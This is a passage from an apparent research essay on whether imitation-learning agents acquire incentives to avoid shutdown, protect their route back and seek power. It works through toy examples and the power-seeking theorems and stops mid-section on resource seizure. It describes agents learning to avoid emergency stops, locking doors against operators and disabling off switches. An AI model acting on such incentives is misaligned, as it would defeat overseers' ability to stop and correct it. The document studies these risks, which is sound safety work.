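Scherer and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning. On some of the tasks, the reinforcement learning robot got −1 at every step so that it would finish as quickly as possible. Success triggers the absorbing state in these tasks, so the robot can end the episode early only by succeeding. If it could also end the episode by dropping the object, the same penalty might teach it to do that.

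Episode endings cause a similar error outside imitation learning. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies agents that learn to reach goals when failure ends the episode. Some methods learn only from the relative frequency of the states that follow an action, so they don't account for the time lost to failure and overestimate the value of dangerous actions. Accounting for the lost time improved both survival and success in reaching goals.

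### From an episode's end to an off switch

A robot that avoids falling isn't resisting shutdown. In Hopper, the simulator ends the episode because of the robot's own posture, and the robot has fallen many times during training. The reward's sign could affect how a robot responds to an operator's switch only if the operator used the switch during training, the program recorded this as an ending, and the robot's actions affected whether it happened. Even then, the robot could learn either to avoid being switched off or to seek it, depending on the sign. With ln D, the toy car would gain from being switched off, so it would have a reason to turn off the ignition itself if it could reach it.

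Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, come closer to the case of shutdown. They start with a policy cloned from demonstrations and let a supervisor press an emergency stop when the policy misbehaves. In one Lunar Lander experiment they set the penalty for a stop to zero, so training should have left the cloned policy unchanged. But the program treated each stop as a terminal state, and the lander learned to avoid stops while its landing success rate collapsed. Pronovost and colleagues explain that a stopped agent can't collect later rewards, and that this loss outweighs everything else.

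Their remedy is to treat a stop as a truncation, meaning that the recording breaks off but the program still counts the estimated value of the next state. Suppose that value is 50, the penalty for a stop is 1, and γ = 0.99. An action that doesn't trigger a stop then has a target value of 49.5. Treating a stop as an ending lowers the target to −1, a drop of 50.5. Treating it as a truncation lowers the target to 48.5, a drop of only the intended 1.

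The lander couldn't disable the emergency stop, so it could avoid stops only by flying differently. In one experiment, the supervisor stopped the lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground, and a method that tried only to minimise stops learned never to approach the ground. Pronovost and colleagues' method, which also keeps the lander close to the cloned policy, learned to land. When the supervisor stopped the lander at speeds the demonstrator had used, this method made it approach more slowly than in any demonstration. An incentive to avoid stops can therefore make an agent depart from the behaviour it was imitating.

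If the reward for the end state is learned, the agent's incentive to avoid being stopped depends on what happened to the demonstrator. Suppose the toy car never leaves the road, but someone sometimes switches it off. The table shows the rewards from an ideal discriminator that can recognise the "off" state, for the reward −ln(1 − D) and γ = 0.99.

| Demonstrator switched off | Learner switched off | Reward per step on the road | Reward per step while off |
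| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | After 100 steps | 0.95 | 0 |
| After 100 steps | After 50 steps | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| After 100 steps | After 100 steps | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| After 100 steps | After 200 steps | 0.55 | 1.32 |

In the first two rows, the car would gain by locking its doors, if it could, against the person who switches it off. In the third it would have no reason to, and in the last it would gain by being switched off sooner. The incentive in the first row comes from the demonstrations, not from survival bias. The demonstrator never visited the "off" state and the car can't return from it, so a return objective favours avoiding it.

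Recordings will often resemble that first row. Kostrikov and colleagues' program adds the absorbing state only to recordings that end in a terminal state, so a recording that reaches a time limit contains no example of "off". Engineers could add recordings in which an operator switches the demonstrator off. But an emergency stop usually comes earlier than a planned one, as in the second row, so the car could still gain by delaying it. Treating stops as truncations would avoid this particular incentive during training. How a trained policy would respond to a switch it had never encountered is a separate question, which researchers have tried to answer with theorems about shutdown in new situations.

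## What else would an agent do to stay near demonstrated states?

Even if no one switches it off, the toy car could fail to get back to demonstrated states. It could fall somewhere it can't return from, or someone could change the surroundings so that they no longer match the demonstrations. A return objective may therefore give the car reasons to protect its route back and to undo changes people make to its surroundings.

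### Fetching a guard rail

The following calculation is an invented illustration, not a published result. The road runs along a ravine. Each step on the road earns 1 and carries a 0.01 risk of a permanent fall. A guard rail would remove the risk, but the car earns nothing while it leaves the road to fetch and fit one. Without the rail, the value *V* of being on the road satisfies

$$V = 1 + 0.99\,\gamma V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{1}{1-0.99\,\gamma}$$

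With the rail, the value is 1/(1 − γ). If the errand takes *n* steps and the car can't fall during it, fetching the rail is worthwhile when γⁿ/(1 − γ) is greater than *V*.

| Discount factor | Road without rail | Road with rail | Longest worthwhile errand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 10 | None |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 100 | 68 steps |
| 0.999 | 91 | 1,000 | 2,395 steps |

At γ = 0.9, even a one-step errand loses more reward than it gains, because most of the falls that the rail would prevent are too far in the future to matter. At γ = 0.99, the car should leave the road for up to 68 steps if the errand requires it. The reward has no term for rails, so the incentive is instrumental.

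A car that learns by trial and error might never find this solution. It would have to take dozens of steps without reward and install the rail by chance before it could learn how useful the rail was.

### When the demonstrator falls too

The calculation assumes a fixed reward for being on the road. An agent that tries to match the demonstrator's occupancy measure may have no use for the rail, depending on how often the demonstrator falls. The table gives discounted time on the road at γ = 0.99 and excludes the time the errand takes.

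| Demonstrator's risk per step | Demonstrator | Learner without rail | Learner with rail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 0.005 | 66.9 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 0 | 100 | 50.3 | 100 |

If the demonstrator falls as often as the learner, the two already match, and adding the rail would create a mismatch. If the demonstrator falls half as often, a learner without the rail spends too little time on the road. Adding the rail makes it spend too much time there, and the error is twice as large. A weaker rail that halved the risk of falling would give a closer match. The full rail produces an exact match only if the demonstrator never falls.

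The recordings may make the demonstrator look safer than she was. If engineers discard every run that ended in the ravine, the learner has to match a driver who never falls, no matter how high her real risk of falling was.

Whether the car should fetch the rail also depends on the discriminator's inputs. The demonstrator drove on a road without a rail, so if the inputs include the rail, the discriminator can tell the two roads apart. If the railed road earns no reward, the car should leave the rail where it is. Often the network will generalise and give the railed road part of the usual reward. At 80% of the usual reward, the rail is worth fetching if the trip takes up to 46 steps, and at 60%, up to 17. At half the usual reward, it isn't worth fetching at all. A protection that isn't in the discriminator's inputs, such as better tyres, wouldn't reduce the reward in this way.

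### Training methods that keep a way back open

Some engineers have trained agents to preserve their ability to return to earlier states. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes a method meant to let robots practise a task repeatedly without a person putting everything back after each attempt. The method trains two policies together, a forward policy that attempts the task and a reset policy that earns reward for reaching states that resemble the starting ones.

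Before the robot takes an action that the forward policy proposes, the program checks the reset policy's estimate of its own future reward after that action. If this value is too low, the program blocks the action and the reset policy takes over. When the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the value is the estimated probability of getting back.

In a small grid world with two equally good goals, the program kept blocking the agent from entering the goal it could never leave. In another grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without lengthening the time needed to solve the task. A simulated robot that pushes a puck eventually earned the same reward as one trained in the usual way, with half as many manual resets. A running robot near a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets as one trained in the usual way and ended up with a higher reward.

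These results show that the value of returning contains enough information to protect a route. Eysenbach and colleagues wrote the rule that blocks the actions, so the results don't show whether an agent would learn to protect the route on its own.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, apply a similar idea to imitation. Their method, RECON, trains a main policy by adversarial imitation inside a learned model of the world. The main policy loses reward wherever the model is uncertain, so it tends to stay in familiar territory and collects little data that could improve the model elsewhere. A second policy, the explorer, collects the missing data. Its reward at each step is

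$$r = D + 10\,U\,G$$

where *D* is the discriminator's score for resembling the demonstrator, *U* is the model's uncertainty and *G*, between 0 and 1, estimates whether the main policy could recover.

To compute *G*, the program simulates a run by the explorer and then hands control to the main policy for five more simulated steps. *G* is high if the discriminator's score returns to the main policy's usual level towards the end of those steps. The explorer therefore earns almost no bonus for reaching an uncertain place with no predicted way back.

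Chen and colleagues compared RECON with a similar method that has no explorer, giving both the same demonstrations and amount of practice. The success rate in a simulated maze was 100% with RECON and 41% without the explorer, and a walking robot scored 594 with RECON and 421 without the explorer. But each task had only three training runs, and RECON did slightly worse on some tasks. When they removed *G* and rewarded uncertainty alone, the learner started well but performed worse later in training, most clearly in the maze and with the walking robot.

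The bonus rewards the explorer for reaching places that already have a way back to demonstrated states. In principle it would also reward actions that create a way back, but the simulated tasks had no obvious equivalent of a guard rail. The explorer is used only during training, and the main policy never receives the bonus.

### A gate that someone else closes

So far the toy car's state has been little more than its position. For most real systems, the state also includes surroundings such as gates, pedestrians and objects on a table. Suppose a gate beside the road was open in every demonstration, and then someone closes it.

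If the gate blocks the road, opening it protects the car's way back, much as the rail does. If the gate only leads into a field, the car may still gain by opening it, because the demonstrations show the road only with the gate open. In that case the incentive isn't strictly instrumental, since the objective rewards the open gate directly, though the difference probably wouldn't matter to the person who closed it.

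Even a weak preference can be enough to make the car reopen the gate. Suppose each step on the road earns a reward of 1 with the gate open and 0.95 with it closed. At γ = 0.99, the discounted totals are 100 and 95, so the car should reopen the gate if doing so takes at most five unrewarded steps. If the closed gate reduced the reward to zero, the car should reopen it however many steps that took.

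Training can teach this behaviour only if the gate affects the reward, someone closes it during practice, and the car can open it. If the gate stays open throughout practice, the trained car's reaction to a closed one depends on how its policy generalises.

### Penalties measured from a starting state

Agents that weren't imitating anyone have shown this kind of interference. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied penalties meant to stop an agent from damaging its surroundings while it does a task. Each penalty compares the current state *s* with a baseline state *s′*. Their own measure is the average loss of reachability:

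$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y}\max\left(R(s';y)-R(s;y),\,0\right)$$

Here |S| is the number of possible states. *R*(x; y) is 1 if *x* and *y* are the same state, gets smaller as the number of steps needed to get from *x* to *y* grows, and is 0 if *y* can't be reached from *x*. Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so it brings a penalty.

In one test, set in a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square. It can get there just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. When the penalty used the starting state as its baseline, the agent knocked the dish off. This avoided a penalty because once the customer has eaten the dish, the agent can't reach any state that contains it.

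Krakovna and colleagues also tried two baselines that account for changes the agent didn't cause, and they added a test in which the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase heading for the end of a belt. The table gives the results for their measure when *R* shrinks with distance.

| Baseline state | Dish on the belt | Vase on the belt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The state at the start | Agent removes it | Agent rescues it |
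| What would exist if the agent had never acted | Customer eats it | Agent rescues it, then puts it back to break |
| What would exist if the agent had skipped its last action | Customer eats it | Agent rescues it |

In the middle row, the vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent collects its reward and then removes the deviation by letting the vase break. With the last baseline, the program also simulates what would happen next, so it can penalize the agent for damage that takes a few steps to appear.

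These were small grid worlds, and the researchers tuned the weight of each penalty separately. The type of penalty mattered too. A cruder one, based only on whether the agent could get back to the starting state, didn't cause interference in the restaurant, because the agent could never get back to that state and the penalty was always at its maximum. In a further test, some penalties based on what would have happened if the agent had never acted led it to disable an off switch, but none based on the starting state did.

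Demonstrated states, like the starting-state baseline, stay fixed when somebody else changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues point out that methods like *Leave no Trace*, which reward an agent for returning to its starting states, have the same weakness.

The closest equivalent to the other baselines would be a demonstrator who also found the gate closed. Ordinary recordings don't include this case if the gate was always open, but interactive imitation can, because the demonstrator shows what she would do in the situations the learner meets. If she would leave the gate alone, the learner is trained to do the same.

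### Agents that seek familiar states

In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents without a task or a demonstrator. An agent in state *s* earns a reward of ln p(s), where *p* is an estimate of how common such states have been so far in the episode. The reward is higher in familiar states, so the agent has a reason to prevent unfamiliar ones.

In Tetris, where random pieces would otherwise fill the board, the agent learned to clear rows and played almost perfectly. In versions of the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. Adding pictures of a desired Tetris board to the agent's past experience also produced a basic form of imitation. Given a checkerboard pattern, the agent placed its pieces to build something similar. It imitated the picture by rearranging its surroundings, without any examples of the right moves.

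In another experiment, which resembles fetching the guard rail, enemies chase the agent in a haunted house. A safe room lies behind doors that move between episodes. Searching for the doors brings more surprise at first but much less later. The agent didn't explore enough to find the room when trained with the familiarity reward alone, but it learned to search for the doors when given an extra bonus for exploration. A long-horizon reward for familiar states can therefore make a detour through unfamiliar ones worthwhile, but the agent may need help during training to discover it.

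A closed gate affects the familiarity reward and imitation differently. Berseth and colleagues estimate *p* from the agent's own experience. If the gate was open for ten steps and then stays closed for more than ten, closed becomes the more familiar state. With 1,000 demonstrated states added at the start, all with the gate open, closed would take about 1,000 steps longer to become more familiar. A discriminator never adjusts in this way, because the demonstrator's recordings still show the gate open however long it stays closed.

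An agent that seeks familiarity takes control of its surroundings in some environments but not others. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) put such an agent in a game with butterflies that fly about at random. It caught them, which stopped the scene from changing. In a maze where nothing moved, it stood still. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) uses the same two games to look for a single objective that works in both.

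When the agent can see only part of the world, it can also avoid surprise by looking away. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this in a world with an empty room and a room full of moving particles. The agent could see only the squares around it and could permanently stop a particle by tagging it.

| What the agent earns reward for | What it learned to do |
| --- | --- |
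| Familiar observations | Often hide in the empty room |
| Gaining information about the world | Find the particles and watch them |
| Keeping its beliefs about the whole world unchanged | Find the particles and stop them |

Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots with the last kind of objective would probably learn to trap or disable one another. Such a robot might also trap or destroy living things, unless it expected cooperation to reduce its uncertainty more.

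The same choice arises in imitation. If the discriminator receives only the car's current camera image, the car can avoid a mismatch by turning the camera away from the closed gate. Looking away doesn't help if the discriminator's input includes a running record of the surroundings.

Matching a demonstrator is also safer for the butterflies than seeking familiarity. If butterflies flew about in the demonstrations, an agent that froze them would produce a recognisably different scene. Matching gives the agent a reason to stop movement only if the demonstrator's surroundings were unusually still.

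### When the discriminator relies on the surroundings

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* gives a reason to expect that a good discriminator will start to use a field gate as the learner improves, even though the gate has nothing to do with driving. At first, the discriminator can identify the learner by its clumsy driving. Once the learner drives well, only irrelevant differences remain, so the discriminator has to use those.

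Suppose the car now drives exactly like the demonstrator, but the gate is closed for half of its practice time. The ideal discriminator gives D = 0.67 when the gate is open and 0 when it is closed. The reward −ln(1 − D) therefore depends only on the gate, and is 1.1 per step when it is open and 0 when it is closed.

Experiments confirm that discriminators use such features. In one, a simulated robot arm had to lift a red block after training on 100 human demonstrations. A version of GAIL scored about 165 out of 200, but its score fell to about 30 when the researchers added two irrelevant blocks. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks began in each of the 100 demonstrations, and it misclassified new demonstrations by the same people as the learner's work. Behaviour cloning, which has no discriminator, did about as well with or without the extra blocks.

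*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* describes a test of this explanation in which every practice run began with a block layout taken from the demonstrations. The layout then no longer distinguished the learner's runs from the demonstrations, and GAIL did much better.

The harm in these experiments was poor lifting, not interference. In principle, the arm could have earned more reward by moving the extra blocks into a memorised layout, but a reward that responds only to 100 exact layouts gives little guidance towards any of them. A gate with two positions would be much easier to learn about. Other features, such as the colour of the robot's gripper, also misled the discriminator, but the arm could not change them. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) raises the broader concern that irrelevant features can lead a learner to states that don't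 correspond to any meaningful behaviour.

The remedy in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* uses pictures from the start of each run, before the demonstrator or the learner has done much. Any difference between their early pictures is probably irrelevant to the task, so training pushes the discriminator to ignore it. With this change, the arm scored about 180 despite the extra blocks.

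If someone closes the gate before the car sets off, the same method should remove the incentive to reopen it, because the early pictures would show the difference. But if someone closes it midway through the drive, the early pictures from both sides show an open gate, so the discriminator can still use the gate and the car still gains by reopening it.

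## Do the power-seeking theorems cover an agent that matches demonstrations?

The toy car had reasons to fetch a guard rail or reopen a gate under particular rewards. The power-seeking theorems are more general mathematical results. They imply, under certain assumptions, that most goals an agent could have would give it a reason to stay running and keep its options open. If they covered imitation learning, researchers wouldn't have to examine every imitation reward separately. A learner that matches its demonstrations meets the condition of the most general theorem, but knowing this barely helps predict what the learner will do.

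### Counting the ways to redirect an agent

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) introduces its theorem with an example from the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man is at a fork in a maze. If he goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the agent controlling him assigns utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, in some order, and picks the outcome with the highest utility. It goes left in the two of the six possible orders that give the ghost 10, and right in the other four.

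The utilities are a parameter, a setting that someone could change without changing the rest of the decision procedure. Permuting the parameter assigns the same numbers to different outcomes. A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, *A*, to another, *B*, if permuting its parameter redirects it from *A* to *B*. More exactly, for a given number *n*, every setting that makes *A* more likely than *B* must have *n* permutations that make *B* more likely than *A*. The permuted settings must all be admissible, and no two may be the same, even if they come from different starting settings.

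The theorem then follows by counting. Each setting that favours *A* comes with *n* settings of its own that favour *B*. So among all the permutations θ′ of any given setting,

$$\#\{\theta' : P(B \mid \theta') > P(A \mid \theta')\} \;\ge\; n \cdot \#\{\theta' : P(A \mid \theta') > P(B \mid \theta')\}$$

where # means "the number of". For Pac-Man, *A* is the ghost, *B* is the two fruits and *n* is 2.

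If an agent compares its options only by their expected utility, *n* is easy to find. The set *B* contains *n* copies of *A* if there are *n* ways of swapping outcomes in pairs that each turn *A* into a different part of *B*. Each way of swapping must leave unchanged the copies made by the others and the full list of options. Swapping the ghost with the cherry gives one copy, and swapping it with the apple gives another.

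Having more outcomes on one side isn't always enough to make the agent tend to go that way. Suppose the right-hand path led to a coin toss between the cherry and the apple. The agent would compare the ghost's utility with the average of the other two. It would go left if the ghost had the 10, go right if the ghost had the 0, and be indifferent if the ghost had the 5. Two orders would favor each direction and two would be ties, so the tendency to go right disappears. No swap can turn a certain outcome into a coin toss, so *B* no longer contains a copy of *A*.

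In 2021 Turner and other colleagues had proved a similar result about optimal policies, which earn the most reward available. The later theorem also covers agents that don't maximise anything, such as a satisficer, which picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough. The table compares a maximiser with a satisficer that accepts any outcome with a utility of at least 3.

| Utility of ghost, cherry, apple | Maximiser's chance of going right | Satisficer's chance of going right |
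| --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 5, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 1 | 1 |

The satisficer favours the right in two orders and the left in none. The four ties don't count for either side, so it meets the condition too. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same for every procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, including one that picks the worst option. A procedure that always goes left, whatever its parameter, doesn't meet the condition.

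In its Pac-Man example, "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" calls going right "power-seeking" because Pac-Man stays alive and still has choices to make. In general, it counts a policy as seeking power if the policy moves to states from which an agent could do well at a wide range of goals.

### Redirecting an imitator

Turner and Tadepalli analyse planning and reinforcement learning. The following application to imitation is an illustration, not a published result.

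A car comes to a junction where the left road leads to a garage and the right road leads to a harbour and a market. The parameter is now the demonstrated distribution, which is the share of the demonstrator's trips that end in each place. Suppose the learner reproduces these shares exactly.

If every demonstrated trip ends in the same place, there are three possible demonstrations. The learner turns left if the trips end at the garage, and right if they end at the harbour or the market. Swapping the garage with the harbour, or with the market, turns the garage demonstration into each of the other two, so imitation is retargetable with *n* = 2. The same is true of mixed demonstrations. If the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, the learner usually turns left only when the garage has the 60% share, which happens in two of the six ways to assign the shares to the three places.

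But a learner whose demonstrator always drove to the garage will drive there too. If the left-hand road led only to the garage and the right-hand road led to 1,000 other places, the theorem would count 1,001 possible demonstrations, 1,000 of which would teach a learner to turn right. This learner would still turn left, because its behaviour depends on the demonstrations people actually gave it.

An imitator meets the condition because it copies faithfully. A learner that turned left whatever the demonstrator did would fail the condition, but it would also be useless. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable. Their example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge. An early algorithm, DQN, never learns to leave the first room, so no change to the reward can redirect it to another one. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores well, and they expect that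 engineers could redirect it to many different outcomes by changing the reward.

This greater flexibility is a reason for concern in agents trained on a hand-written reward, because the engineer may not know which behaviour the reward favours. An engineer who records a trip to the garage has already seen the behaviour the agent is meant to copy, but this helps only if the agent imitates it well. An agent that earns more reward by prolonging the episode may never finish the trip, even if the demonstrator clearly did.

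It also matters which outcomes the parameter can steer the agent towards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player can begin with any of five actions. Turner and Tadepalli imagine that four of them lead to death and the fifth, climbing down the ladder, does not. Most reward functions over the first action alone would then favour one of the four deadly actions, but most reward functions over later outcomes would favour the ladder.

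Behaviour cloning is retargetable over actions. When the car is on the verge, a label can be "steer back" or "carry on", so the possible labels are evenly split and the theorem predicts no tendency to return. Occupancy matching is retargetable over where the car spends its time, which is closer to the kind of retargetability that worries Turner and Tadepalli. They consider retargetability over actions less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

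The count may be more informative about the demonstrators. People have goals of their own, and most goals are easier to achieve with a full tank, some money and a working car. If drivers are equally likely to be going to the garage, the harbour or the market, two-thirds of their trips will go right. A learner trained on all of those trips will go right, and refuel, as often as the drivers did.

### A new situation with an off switch

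Demonstrations can't settle how the car should act in situations they don't cover, such as its first encounter with an off switch. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, study this problem for agents trained by reinforcement learning.

They assume that training gives the agent a goal, represented as a reward for each state. The training-compatible goal set contains every goal under which the agent's actions in its training states are optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end. It also includes goals that differ only in their rewards for states the agent has never visited, because those rewards had no effect on its behaviour during training.

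Suppose the agent is now in an unfamiliar state, where it can either shut down or go on to other unfamiliar places. Shutting down earns the reward for "off" once. The agent can collect the reward for another place many times by staying there or coming back. Let *V* be the expected number of visits to that place, with later visits discounted. If a goal makes shutting down optimal, then

$$r_{\text{off}} \;\ge\; V\, r_{\text{place}}$$

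Swapping the two rewards lets the agent collect *V* times *r*_off by going to the place, but only *r*_place by shutting down. If *V* is greater than 1 and no reward is negative, avoiding shutdown becomes the better choice. The new goal is still compatible with training because the swap changes rewards only in unfamiliar states.

With *n* such places, each goal that favours shutting down has *n* counterparts that favour avoiding it, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal in the set. The probability that training produces a goal that favours avoiding shutdown is therefore at least *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 75% with three places.

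The theorem guarantees only that at least half of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, but the real share can be much higher. Suppose there is one yard, and the car can reach it in a single step and then stay there for ever. At γ = 0.99, *V* is 100, so shutting down is the better choice only if "off" has at least 100 times the yard's reward. If both rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the chance of that is 0.5%, so 99.5% of goals favour avoiding shutdown.

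Fewer places count when the discount factor is lower. If the car can stay in a yard for ever, *V* exceeds 1 when the yard is within 459 steps at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 0.9 the yard must be within 22 steps.

### Does a discriminator's reward meet the assumptions?

Krakovna and Kramar list six assumptions behind their result and ask other researchers to investigate how likely those assumptions are to hold. The assessments in the table are for the toy car, supposing it learned by adversarial imitation from recordings in which nobody was ever switched off. They don't come from Krakovna and Kramar's paper.

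| Assumption | Does it hold for the toy car? |
| --- | --- |
| The agent learns a goal | Unknown, since the policy may consist of reflexes |
| Training picks the goal at random from the compatible ones | Probably not, since similar places usually get similar scores |
| There are finitely many states and actions | Yes, but not for a real car with continuous steering |
| No reward is negative | Yes for −ln(1 − D), no for ln D |
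| The discount factor is high | Yes at γ = 0.99 |
| The agent can't reach any training state from the new one | Not if the car can get back to the road |

The last assumption matters most because it excludes the situation in which a return objective has the most influence. If each step on the road earns a reward of 1, going back from one step away is worth 99 at γ = 0.99, so a single reward for shutting down would have to be at least 100 to compete. The case for avoiding shutdown can therefore be stronger when this assumption fails, and we can see this without counting permutations.

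Suppose instead that someone ships the car to an island from which it can't return, so the assumption holds. If the car's goal rewards only demonstrated states, every place on the island earns 0, and so does being off. The swaps in the proof then only exchange zeros, and the car has no reason to prefer staying on or being off. Such a goal gives the car a reason to avoid shutdown only while it can still get back to demonstrated states, and the theorem doesn't apply in that case.

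A real discriminator would probably give partial credit to island roads that look like the ones at home. The car would then have a reason to stay on and drive there because those roads resemble the recordings, not because of the number of places on the island.

The proof also depends on counting the reward for "off" only once. Some versions of adversarial imitation give the end of an episode its own learned reward, which the agent collects at every later step. Suppose being off earns 1 per step, and a distant yard with *V* = 37 earns 2 per visit. At γ = 0.99, shutting down is worth 100 and the yard 74. If we swap the rewards, shutting down is worth 200 and the yard 37, so shutting down is better in both cases. Swapping would work only with places the car could reach about as quickly as "off" and occupy as constantly.

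Finally, the goals Krakovna and Kramar consider attach rewards only to states. A learner could acquire the goal of acting as the demonstrator would. If the demonstrator would let an operator switch her car off, the learner would too, no matter how many other places it could visit by staying on. Their set excludes such goals, which are perhaps the most natural ones for an imitator to learn.

### What the theorems leave unproved

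Even a theorem that covered imitators might not show that they are dangerous. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that something can be useful for most goals even if most agents don't pursue it. More money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. To support fears of catastrophe, a theorem would have to show that agents are likely to pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity.

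Thorstad directs his criticism mainly at the 2021 theorem but expects much of it to apply to later ones. He argues that avoiding shutdown is different from seeking control over people. The toy car, for example, could lock its doors against an operator just to get back to the road, and then drive up and down it indefinitely. Keeping options open may not require disempowering anyone either. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could even reduce an agent's options, for example by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

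Another objection is to how the theorems count states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour going there, so engineers could make agents harmless by adding more states to it. If that sounds absurd because any sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to the agent's behaviour, and we can't infer much from "off" being only one state.

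The junction example has the same problem. If the garage has 1,000 numbered parking bays and each counts as a separate destination, most possible demonstrations now send the learner left. But the roads and the recordings are the same, and the learner behaves exactly as before.

The objection from Thorstad that matters most for imitation is that agents act on the values they have, not on permutations of them. In his example, he would help an old woman cross the street and wouldn't rob her. Swapping the values he assigns to those two outcomes would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options doesn't make his turning out badly any more likely. Counting permutations is relevant only if training could easily have produced the permuted values.

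This objection seems right in demonstrated situations. An agent trained on recordings of trips to the garage won't learn to prefer the harbour unless something goes badly wrong. The objection is weaker where there are no recordings, because training then puts no direct pressure on the agent to value one unfamiliar place over another, so a swap between them is possible. Krakovna and Kramar partly anticipate the objection by permuting only rewards that training leaves open. But they still have to assume that training selects at random among the remaining goals, and they offer no evidence for this.

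Thorstad expects capable systems to generalise better than that, because they learn from broad data and can understand moral reasons. To illustrate this, he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused. An answer in a conversation is weak evidence of how a system would act if it had the opportunity and something to gain.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) sees some truth in the idea that most goals favour power, but objects that the existing theorems rely on narrow assumptions, including that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, or that its training aimed at this. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem does make such an assumption, but Turner and Tadepalli's main theorem also covers procedures with no reward, which is why it applies to the car at the junction. The objection does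 matter for occupancy matching, because there may be no fixed reward with the same solutions.

Tarsney considers agents that maximise expected utility, with a utility function drawn at random in a way that favours no outcome over another. In his simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if the agent could bring about everything it could from the other position, and more. He proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If the extra power expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

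Staying switched on roughly fits this definition, since a running car can usually get the same result as being off by doing nothing. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. If the car leaves the road to fetch a guard rail, it gains safety and loses time, so neither choice includes everything the other offers. Tarsney shows that such choices can't always be ranked by power without information about the agent's goals. He thinks the idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

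Random goals are meant to represent ignorance about what an agent wants. With an imitator, we have recordings of the demonstrations, which can contradict a prediction based on random goals. On Tarsney's account, for example, most agents should take free information, because knowing more never reduces what they can do. But policies copied from a demonstrator who already knows the way don't learn to read road signs. Anyone who had watched the recordings would probably predict this, but a prediction from random goals would be wrong.

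Researchers could test how well the number of reachable places predicts an imitator's choices in situations the recordings don't cover. They could train a few hundred cars on the same recordings, each with different random starting weights, and bring each car to an unfamiliar fork where one road leads to ten fenced yards and the other to a single yard. All the yards would be equally close and equally unlike the recordings, and the car could stay in whichever it chose. If training picked goals at random, about 91% of the cars should take the road to the ten yards. If the researchers then swapped the yards between the two roads, about 91% should take the other road. If each road instead drew about the same share of cars as before the swap, the number of places an agent could reach would be a poor guide to which goals imitation produces.

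## Would an agent that gained power still pass as the demonstrator?

The power-seeking theorems rely on counting the goals an agent might have. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue from what people have done. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be easy to tell apart from a person. A highly capable imitator would probably imitate people well, so it probably wouldn't do this.

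The argument appeared in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, and a manuscript was online by April 2024. It concerns supervised learning, such as very large-scale behaviour cloning. Cohen and Hutter think that anyone who disagrees has to explain in detail how training a system to be indistinguishable from people could produce something so unlike them. They reply to six attempted explanations, two of which are most relevant to imitators that act in the world.

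### Would a predictor seize resources to predict better?

One objection, which Cohen and Hutter trace to a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that predicting a person well may require choosing what to think about. Part of the program might make those choices with the goal of predicting accurately. More computers would help it predict, and control over humanity would give it every existing computer.

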